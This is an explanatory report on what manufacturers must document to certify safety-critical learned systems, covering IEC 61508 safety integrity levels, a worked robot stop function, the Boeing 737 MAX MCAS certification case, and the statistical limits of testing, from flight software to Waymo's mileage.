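# What Manufacturers Must Document and Explain to Certify the Safety of Learned Systems

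## How safety-relevant software is certified, and where learned systems do not fit

Safety certification is a formal decision that a product, or the process used to make it, meets stated safety requirements. Aircraft, cars, medical devices and industrial machines all go through some form of it, and the company seeking approval supplies most of the evidence. The methods for judging that evidence were developed for mechanical parts and later for software that programmers write line by line. They are poorly suited to learned systems, which are products or parts of products whose behaviour comes from training on data. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 research papers on the problem and concluded that no certification method for such software existed. Authorities have since begun to write their own rules, which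 differ considerably between industries.

### Who takes part

The manufacturer is the company that applies for approval and is responsible for the product, whatever title the law uses. The assessor judges the evidence. The authority is the state body that can keep a product off the market or order it withdrawn. It sometimes does the assessment itself, but in other cases it never sees the evidence.

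Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product complies, and the authority checks afterwards, if at all. Car makers in the United States and makers of most machines sold in the European Union certify their products this way. The company can keep the evidence in its archive for years without an outsider reading it.

Under independent assessment, a manufacturer needs an outside organisation's approval before it can sell its product. In EU law, this organisation is called a notified body. A member state designates it, and the manufacturer hires and pays it.

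Under the third arrangement, an authority gives permission before the product goes into use. Permission that covers every unit of one design is called a type approval, which is the usual route for cars in Europe. Authorities rarely do all the examining themselves and delegate parts of it to outside test organisations and, in aviation, to employees of the manufacturer.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standard for safety-related electronics but does not certify products itself. The foreword to a recent draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), leaves that to independent certification bodies. Standards matter because safety regulators treat them as "accepted good practice", according to an overview by IEC (2022). For Britain, IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional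 Safety* (2024), guidance from a professional body for engineers, describes two ways to show that a system is safe. A manufacturer with well-established technology normally shows that it followed the standards. Where no standard fits, it has to argue for safety from first principles, and IET recommends caution if the consequences could be severe. Most learned systems still have to take the second route.

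### What a conventional standard asks for

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of a product's safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. Unlike a fence, a pressure control protects people only if it reads the pressure and opens the valve. Sector standards for machinery, process plants, nuclear plants and road vehicles build on IEC 61508. The current second edition dates from 2010. Voting on the general part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the edition's expected date.

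The manufacturer starts with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the equipment could hurt someone, and derives safety functions from it. IEC's overview gives the example of a valve that should open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from bursting. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be, expressed as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level corresponds to a band of failure rates, which Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* sets out.

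| Level | Failures when called on, for functions that act rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use | The hourly band as average time between failures of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
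| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Suppose that a hazard would kill one person every ten years if nothing guarded against it. A protective function that fails once in 80 demands, which is SIL 1, reduces that to one death every 800 years. The intervals in the last column need to be long because many machines may be in use at once. A thousand units running continuously at the weak end of SIL 2 would produce a dangerous failure about every six weeks.

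These rates mean different things for hardware and for software. Relays wear out, and their maker can calculate a rate by counting failures across thousands of them. Software fails because somebody specified or wrote something wrong, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers call this a systematic failure. The third edition states that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified". It therefore adopts the convention that a manufacturer that has met all the requirements for a level may claim the corresponding failure rate. A claim that a piece of SIL 3 software fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours rests on its manufacturer having followed practices that industry, from experience and judgement, associates with software that reliable, rather than on a measurement of the failure rate.

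Manufacturers must produce much of the required evidence before writing any code, and accident data suggest why. IEC's overview cites a study by the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, of 34 incidents involving control systems. The investigators traced 44% of the incidents mainly to the specification, 20% to changes after commissioning, and 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small, but the specification was the main cause about three times as often as design and implementation.

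The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, publishes a 74-page checklist for assessors of software under the 2010 edition. It gives a good idea of the records a manufacturer must keep. The manufacturer needs a development plan and a software safety requirements specification in which every requirement is precise, unambiguous and individually numbered. It also needs a validation plan that sets the input signals, expected outputs and pass mark, and the assessor must agree to the plan's scope. The manufacturer must also keep design documents, code, reviews and test results. All these records must be under configuration management, which is version control strict enough that the manufacturer can rebuild any earlier release. The demands increase with the level. At SIL 3 the manufacturer must show that its requirements are complete, for example by working through every state the system can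 be in, and at SIL 4 it must write the specification in a formal mathematical notation.

An assessor using the checklist also takes much on trust. Many items require only confirming that a document exists, has a revision number and has been reviewed and approved, which an assessor can do without understanding the software. To check the content, the assessor reads a sample of the requirements. The Association advises choosing difficult ones (timing, interfaces, complex logic, anything that changed late) and enlarging the sample where problems appear. A requirement that went through many versions is also a warning sign.

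The last step is an independent assessment of the whole file. Under the 2010 edition, the assessor can be another person in the same company at the lowest level, but must come from a separate organisation at SIL 4. The third edition adds an annex on the minimum independence of the people who verify, validate, audit and assess.

A manufacturer may organize its documentation as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The 2025 draft from IEC mentions it as one way to show conformity. The main claim might be that a robot's moving arm cannot hit anyone. That claim depends on narrower ones, which are that the list of hazards is complete, that some safety function covers each hazard, and that each function reaches its required level. Each line of argument ends in a document that the assessor can inspect. For a new kind of product,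 this has an advantage over a checklist, because a gap in the argument is visible even if no checklist item covers it. The drawback is that the manufacturer decides what to argue, and the assessor has no fixed list to check it against. Tambon and colleagues describe an American aviation proposal that replaces detailed rules with three broad properties, and they found it hard to enforce for that reason.

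Any such claim holds only within an operating domain, the stated conditions under which the system should work. For a car, these include roads, weather and speeds.

### One stop function, from hazard to test record

An industrial robot stands in a fenced cell with a door. *Safety-related application software for machinery* (Huelke, Becker and Eggeling, 2024) includes cells like this among its worked examples for machine builders. The entries in the following table are fictitious, but manufacturers produce these types of documents under IEC 61508.

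| Document | Entry for this function |
|---|---|
| Hazard and risk analysis | H-07: someone opens the door and walks in while the arm is moving. Crushing injury. SIL 2 required. |
| System safety requirements specification | SF-03: when the door opens, the arm comes to a standstill within 0.5 seconds. It stays still until someone closes the door and presses reset. |
| Software safety requirements specification | SW-12: if either of the two door contacts reads "open", switch on the stop output within 50 milliseconds. SW-13: if the contacts disagree for longer than 200 milliseconds, report a fault and block the reset. |
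| Software validation plan | For SW-12: the sequence of contact signals to apply, the expected output, the time limit. |
| Software design | Module DOOR_STOP, with a matrix that shows which input triggers which output. |
| Source code and review record | Nine lines of code, with a second programmer's comments and signature. |
| Module test record | T-12-1: contact A opens, stop output on after 20 milliseconds. Pass. |
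| System validation record | V-03: tester opens the door with the arm at full speed, standstill after 0.41 seconds. Pass. |
| Functional safety assessment report | Assessor followed SW-12 from H-07 to V-03 and back. No gap found. |

The last row depends on traceability, which means that anyone can follow a requirement through the documents to a test result, and back. An assessor traces in both directions to check whether each hazard is covered by a passed test and whether each line of code serves a requirement. For a function this small, the tracing takes an afternoon. The two contacts have only four possible combinations, so testers can try all of them in every state of the program.

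A strong part of a control system does not make up for a weak one. Bohlscheid (2025) gave an example at a workplace safety conference, using the grades a to e from a related machinery standard. If the hardware is graded d and the application software c, the whole control system is graded c.

### The same function with a trained classifier

The manufacturer now replaces the fence and door with a camera that films the floor around the robot. An image classifier labels each picture "person" or "clear", and the label "person" switches on the same stop output as before. The classifier is a neural network, a program with perhaps millions of numerical parameters. Training has adjusted these parameters until the network's labels match those that people gave to a large set of example pictures.

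The top of the chain still applies to a learned system. The arm can still crush people, and it must still stop before it reaches them. IET holds that a specification at this level should not depend on the technology. The stop output and the wiring also stay conventional. The software safety requirements are the first step that is hard to apply to a learned system.

SW-12 specified two contacts and a time limit. Its replacement has to define what a person looks like to a camera, and nobody can write a complete definition. It would have to cover a hand reaching in, a fitter crouching behind a pallet, a visitor in a long raincoat, and cases nobody has thought of. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the lack of a specification in advance first among its verification problems. In practice, the example pictures take the place of a written definition, and Tambon and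 colleagues argue that the specification therefore has to include the data and the learning process.

Ordinary specifications have gaps as well. IET's example is the rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red light, which is wrong when the signal has broken down or a police officer waves the traffic on. But an engineer who finds such a gap can add the exception to the specification and the code. To correct the classifier, the engineer collects more pictures, retrains it and hopes that the correction also works on pictures outside the training set.

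Code review is much less useful for a learned classifier. A reviewer can check the program that runs the network, but the same program could run a network trained for a different task. The classifier's behaviour depends on its parameters, and the assessor can't trace a requirement such as SW-12 to the parameters that fulfil it, or trace a single parameter back to its purpose. Explanation methods, which produce a human-readable account of why a model gave an output, are meant to restore this link.

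A learned system's behaviour comes from its training data, so faults in the data become faults in the product. If every worker in the training pictures wears an orange vest, the system may learn to detect vests instead of workers. IET recounts an anecdote about a fish-recognition system that had learned to recognise the fingers holding the fish. Tests reveal such a mistake only if the test pictures lack the same flaw, so IET calls for independent training and test data and suggests separate teams for development and testing.

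Even good test data cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The number of possible black-and-white pictures of just 640 by 480 points, with 256 shades of grey, has about 740,000 digits, while the door contacts have four combinations. Almost all of those pictures are noise that no camera will ever record, so the manufacturer has to specify which ones matter. This makes the operating domain much harder to write. The door switch needed only a range of temperatures and voltages on a data sheet, but the camera's domain includes lighting, clothing, posture, dust and the layout of the hall. IET adds that a manufacturer should also consider inputs that arrive when another part has failed, such as a faulty camera, and those that an attacker might produce. The inputs also drift as the light changes with the seasons and sensors age, so pictures that once represented the hall may stop doing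 so.

If the manufacturer edits DOOR_STOP, it writes an impact analysis, reruns the affected tests and files a new version. Retraining the classifier on a thousand extra pictures, however, can change every parameter at once. The new classifier may miss a posture that the old one caught, and an impact analysis has no obvious way to identify a part that stayed the same. Regression tests, which repeat old tests on a new version, help somewhat, and IEC (2026) lists them among the new requirements in the third edition's software part. Repeating the whole validation is safer. The archive also needs to include the pictures, labels and training settings so that the manufacturer can rebuild an earlier release. IET considers a classifier that keeps learning while the robot works inconsistent with conventional standards, which require an impact assessment and fresh verification for every change before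 the system returns to service.

A safety integrity level (SIL) for software rests on the convention that good practice achieves the claimed failure rate, not on a measurement of that rate. A manufacturer that cannot follow the practice therefore cannot claim the level, however well its classifier performs. Testing is unlikely to make up for this. IET doubts that tests alone could demonstrate the failure rates in the SIL table, and conventional standards never relied on tests alone either. Engineers have had decades to agree on practices that keep errors out of hand-written safety software, but IET finds no such agreement yet for learned systems.

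A fair objection is that this is too strict for a good classifier, since workers tape over door switches and a camera might protect them better. The IET accepts that AI could raise overall safety, but requires evidence of this for the whole installation, where other protections also count.

In the meantime, IET passes on advice from the ISO/IEC report, in order of preference. The manufacturer should apply the existing standards wherever they still work, which covers much of the robot cell. Where they do not, it should find other measures that serve the same principles and justify them. Learning assurance is based on this idea. It consists of planned checks on data, training and the trained model, and Europe's aviation authority has developed it furthest. If neither option is possible, safety should not depend on the learned part. In the robot cell, that could mean a laser scanner with hand-written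 logic that stops the arm regardless of the classifier's output, while the camera is used only to slow the arm down early. A component like that scanner is called a runtime guard. It is simpler than the learned part, verified by conventional methods and able to overrule it.

### Four things called understanding

People who dispute whether an assessor must understand a learned system tend to conflate several kinds of knowledge, which the robot cell example helps to separate.

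An assessor can understand a product's intended function, its operating domain, and the hazards it guards against. This knowledge comes from the hazard analysis and the system requirements, and it changes little when a camera replaces the door.

An assessor can use the manufacturer's own records to understand the development process, including who chose and labelled the pictures and who ran the tests. An audit can check these records against what the manufacturer's staff do.

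Understanding the model's inner workings would mean being able to explain why it classified a particular picture as "clear". Nothing in a conventional file explains this, whereas DOOR_STOP's output can be explained from its nine lines of code.

An assessor can also understand the system's limits in use: when it fails, how often, and what happens next. They may know from tests that the classifier misses crouching people in dim light, and that the scanner then stops the arm, without knowing why the classifier misses them.

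Short hand-written programs were easy to understand as a whole. Anyone who read SW-12 and its code learned the purpose, the mechanism and most of the limits in one sitting, so there was little need for the older standards to specify which of these an assessor had to understand. With a trained system, someone can know the purpose and some of the limits without knowing the mechanism, and the debate is mostly about whether assessors need to understand the mechanism too. Those who think they don't can point out that assessors of large conventional programs read only a sample of the code. The best reply is that limits found by testing hold for the test conditions, and predicting behaviour under other conditions requires knowing the mechanism. The rules for aircraft, cars, medical devices, machinery and general-purpose AI models differ in which of these kinds of understanding they require.

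## The Boeing 737 MAX: an approval that rested on the manufacturer's account

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents a faulty sensor triggered a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which kept pushing the nose down until the pilots could not recover. MCAS was conventional software, not a learned system, but the case is included because official inquiries documented what the assessor, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew about MCAS when it approved the aircraft in March 2017, and whom it relied on. The longest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), for which the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records.

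### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate to qualified private persons. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA delegates this work to a manufacturer, and some of the manufacturer's engineers then decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design complies with the rules. Boeing calls these engineers authorized representatives and pays them, but in this role they are supposed to serve the FAA and the flying public.

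The FAA delegates work to manufacturers by certification plan. Each plan covers one area of the aircraft and lists the documents that will show compliance. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 plans to Boeing. It had at first kept the approval of the two safety assessments that dealt with MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated that document's approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and left Boeing to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

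Aviation authorities have good reasons to delegate certification work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, wrote in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that most authorities delegate because it gives them access to expertise they lack. Workload is another reason. The FAA's Boeing office had to make the findings it kept and supervise those it delegated, and the panel found that it was short of staff and that some of its engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the MAX. The safety record under this system was very good, with one airline passenger death in the United States in more than ten years. The panel thought that delegating a high share of the work does not in itself compromise safety, provided the authority stays involved enough to judge the manufacturer's proposals. It concluded that the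 FAA knew too little about MCAS to do so.

### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the wing met the air at a steep angle, engine thrust tended to raise the nose further. In one required test manoeuvre, the pilot felt the control column slacken, although the rules require the force to increase smoothly. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The first version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airline flights rarely encounter.

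In the spring of 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe the function. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasized the function's novelty, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to present the function to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older 737 function that also moves the stabilizer. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. Training mattered commercially because one of Boeing's design objectives was for pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator sessions.

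Boeing disputes the inference. It told the House committee in September 2020 that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not conceal the function's existence, and that MCAS technically belongs to the Speed Trim system. But the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), whose 2020 timeline the committee quotes, found that Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a modification that would activate only under limited conditions, so FAA engineers never reviewed it in detail. The FAA and Boeing drew up 88 issue papers to settle how the MAX's unusual features would meet the rules, but none was specifically about MCAS.

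On 30 March 2016 Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign of MCAS because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. MCAS could now act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. A few hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, saying it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether Forkner knew about it. In January 2017 Boeing also asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the table of differences between the old and new models, which pilots' training is based on.

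Boeing says that it repeatedly told the FAA about the redesigned MCAS's wider speed range and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. Courthouse News, reporting on the inspector general's timeline, confirms that flight-test personnel knew about the change but says that the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. Boeing did not submit certification documents that described the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment still described the old function, and that Boeing had updated the later safety assessments inconsistently. The FAA board that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS, so it could not judge whether pilots needed training on it.

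An assessor who followed the documents from hazard to test result would therefore have been checking an earlier version of the function. The FAA's own draft review after the first crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system, or its links to other systems, from the safety assessment.

### The four-second assumption

Boeing's hazard analysis depended on how fast a pilot would react if MCAS activated by mistake. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows one second to recognize a malfunction and three to respond, and Boeing used the four-second total as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have moved it a little over one degree in that time, which Boeing considered manageable.

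The redesign made this assumption much more important. At the same rate, a function limited to 0.6 degrees stops by itself after about two seconds, before the pilot is expected to respond. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, it continues for more than nine seconds, so the extent of the movement depends on how quickly the pilot reacts.

Boeing had evidence that four seconds could be too short. In simulator tests in 2012, one pilot stopped a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", which in FAA usage means that people are likely to die. An engineer asked his colleagues whether to rate the failure catastrophic, assuming some pilots would be slow, or to keep the milder rating of hazardous and rely on training, and they kept the milder rating. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents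 between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives wrote, reviewed or received them. Boeing has found no record that anyone gave the documents to the FAA, and according to the committee's timeline, no specific rule required Boeing to do so.

Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should never lead to a catastrophe, but Boeing's rating did not require MCAS to use a second sensor. The MAX had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight. An earlier version of MCAS, on a military tanker, used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

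Boeing also had to show that the probability of a hazardous failure was below one in ten million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that Boeing had reached this figure partly by estimating that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions only one-thousandth of the time, so the failure itself only had to be rarer than one in ten thousand. The panel did not regard this method as standard industry practice. It is also hard to reconcile with the accidents, since a false sensor reading can trigger MCAS on an ordinary flight.

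In December 2015, a Boeing engineer serving as an authorized representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause MCAS to malfunction. In June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS was counteracting his adjustments, another engineer asked what would happen if a sensor reading were faulty. A colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. A review meeting that month decided against a redesign. Boeing later explained that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage repeated activations with well-understood techniques. Boeing recorded this reasoning in an email but not in the formal certification records.

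On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times while the same faulty sensor set off several other warnings, which Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced. The panel found no study supporting the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure. Part of that guidance dates from the 1960s, when pilots watched the autopilot constantly. The panel also pointed out that test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know which failure is coming.

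After an investigation of about twenty months, the Senate Commerce Committee accused Boeing of inappropriately influencing the FAA's repeat simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could return to service.

### A process that both sides followed

The inquiries had different authors and limits. The Joint Authorities Technical Review worked for about five months and published its members' recommendations without requiring consensus. DOT Office of Inspector General (2020) set out a timeline and made no recommendations. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported. The House report's judgements about motive therefore deserve some caution, though the emails and minutes it quotes are much harder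 to dismiss.

They agree on the main point, that the FAA had heard about MCAS only in fragments, which went to separate groups, and nobody there put them together. In February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* reported that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The panel added that there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorized representatives, and recommended that they be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

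Understanding of MCAS was also limited inside Boeing. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved it without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a company pilot had needed more than ten seconds to react. He told the committee that the aircraft was safe because Boeing had defined, delivered and certified it through its process.

Boeing and the FAA had largely followed the process. The 2021 audit found that they kept to established procedures and still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb. The FAA's unfinished review after the Lion Air crash listed gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no violation of the rules. The House committee's senior Republicans said in a statement carried by AJOT that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind it needed another look. The House majority went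 further and concluded that a system that finds such an aircraft compliant is itself defective. On this evidence, the majority has the better argument, at least about the disclosure rules, because Boeing could withhold the ten-second result without breaking a specific rule.

Reading MCAS's code would have been easy compared with interpreting a trained network. But the FAA's certification engineers lacked basic facts about how far MCAS could move the tail, which sensor it read and what happened when that sensor failed. A manufacturer can supply such facts about a learned system too, but an assessor who gets them only from the manufacturer relies on its account as the FAA did.

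### Legal liability for deceiving an assessor

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge concerned Boeing's dealings with the FAA group that sets pilot training, not the safety of the design. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about MCAS, and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. The government would drop the charge after three years if the company kept its promises. Less than a tenth of the money was a criminal penalty, and the rest was compensation, mostly for airlines. Prosecutors also charged Forkner with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

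In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024, and the two sides negotiated a new deal that avoided a conviction. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the government's request but made clear that he disagreed, as Wicho, a Spanish blogger, reported in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (2025).

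Civil claims against Boeing have had mixed results. A federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). The Fourth Circuit overturned the class certification that had let investors sue as a group over accusations that Boeing concealed safety problems (Law360, *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*).

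### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It obliges manufacturers of large airliners to give certain information to the FAA itself, whatever the agency has delegated:

- the design, purpose and failure modes of any system that operates a safety-critical flight function, or changes the aircraft's path or speed, without a command from the crew
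- any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome
- any handling characteristic that meets the rules only with the help of software
- the safety assessments for such systems

MCAS would have fallen under every item. The manufacturer must also report new findings and design changes that would materially alter what it has submitted, and the flight manual must describe the systems in the first item. A company that knowingly violates these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, far less than the price of an airliner.

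The Act also restricts delegation. If a design feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it lets the manufacturer's staff make findings about that feature, except in routine matters. The manufacturer's managers may not interfere with employees who act for the FAA.

These duties now cover results like the ten-second one, but they still depend on the manufacturer to recognize that a failure is hazardous or that a change is material. Boeing's engineers judged in 2016 that repeated activation was no worse than a single one. A company that made the same mistake in good faith today might report too little, so the requirement that the FAA check the human-factors assumptions itself is probably the better protection.

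Evidence on how well the reforms work is limited. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the unit of employees who act for the FAA, which gave managers fewer ways to retaliate against them. Managers could still do so, particularly through pay and furlough rankings. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found the agency's oversight of Boeing's factories "not effective". One reason, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), was that the agency did not use data to choose what to audit. The Inspector General's audit covered Boeing's production and did not test the new disclosure duties.

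## Whether testing can replace understanding: the arithmetic from flight software to driverless cars

The FAA could have learned how MCAS worked from documents that Boeing already had. No such document exists for a trained network, so its assessor has to decide whether test results are enough. Many safety engineers say they are not, because tests only sample a system's behaviour, and only knowledge of how the system works can justify conclusions about untested situations.

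An engineer who has tested a bridge with a 40-tonne load does not need to test it with 30, because the mechanics of bridges rule out a collapse under the lighter load. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that software does not allow this inference. Its output can jump between nearly identical inputs, and it fails on particular combinations of events, not when some measurable stress gets too high. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby extend the argument to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Conventional assurance requires a thorough understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for learned components.

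Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Tests drawn at random from the conditions of use support a conclusion about untested cases, whatever is inside the system, just as a pollster can estimate an election result from a random sample of a thousand voters without knowing why any of them votes that way. The difficulty is the number of tests needed, which depends on how rare failures have to be.

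### The bound for failure-free operation

Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). An assessor who has seen T failure-free hours cannot exclude a bad system that got lucky, but can work out how bad it could be before such luck becomes implausible. At the usual 95% confidence, that means a chance of 5%:

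e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

A thousand hours without failure support a claim of at most three failures per thousand hours. To support a stricter claim, the tester divides three by the target hourly failure rate and runs the system for that many hours without a failure.

| Target | Failure-free operation needed | One unit, running day and night | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
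| One failure in 100,000 hours (weak end of SIL 1) | 300,000 hours | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| One in 10 million hours (weak end of SIL 3) | 30 million hours | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours (critical aircraft systems) | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years | 342 years |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US roads, 2013) | 275 million miles | 1,256 years at 25 mph | 15 months |

The bound holds only if the tests match the conditions of use, someone notices every failure, and the system stays the same throughout. Bounds on generalisation, a network's performance on new data, also depend on representative samples. One failure during the run raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two failures raise it to 6.3.

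Littlewood and Strigini point out that allowing only one failure in a billion hours, which may look excessively strict, still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. They add that each aircraft has many critical systems.

### Flight software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, considered a requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. With a single unit on test, the first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear on average. With 10,000 units on test, it would still take 114 years.

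They then examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as programmers remove bugs. In one published experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would require running the program for about 340,000 years.

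Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns from testing diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

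Aviation's software guidelines therefore set no numerical target for software errors and call for good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that this keeps a very strict requirement but accepts evidence that cannot show it has been met. The general standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

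Statistical testing could not certify even conventional flight software, whose code engineers could read, so its limits are not unique to learned systems. Learned systems are harder to certify because the other evidence, such as code review and traceability, is weaker for them.

### From flight hours to road miles

Road deaths are frequent enough to make the calculation less hopeless. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, applied it to driverless cars to find how far a fleet would have to drive to support three claims, each at 95% confidence. The years in brackets are how long this would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

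| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the fleet has no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

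Smaller improvements take even longer to detect. A fleet that caused 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive 215 billion miles to demonstrate the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, and called for other methods, such as simulation, and for rules that authorities revise as evidence comes in.

Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, replied on a mailing list that testers should count crashes instead of deaths. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) argues that seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from being fatal when a computer is driving. If testers counted crashes, a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough. Counting crashes works only if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's, which depends on the kinds of crashes it has.

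### What Waymo's mileage can show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. It publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of fault.

For injuries, the sample is large enough to rule out chance. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, a reduction of 82%. Any remaining doubt is about whether the comparison is valid. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing crashes per mile is valid only if the roads, places and operating conditions also match. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. It also raises the human figure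 because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, at 1.28 versus 4.06 crashes per million miles, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported. But outsiders can only partly check such figures, because federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, while the mileage comes from the company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that crash-rate studies can cover only operators that choose to publish their miles.

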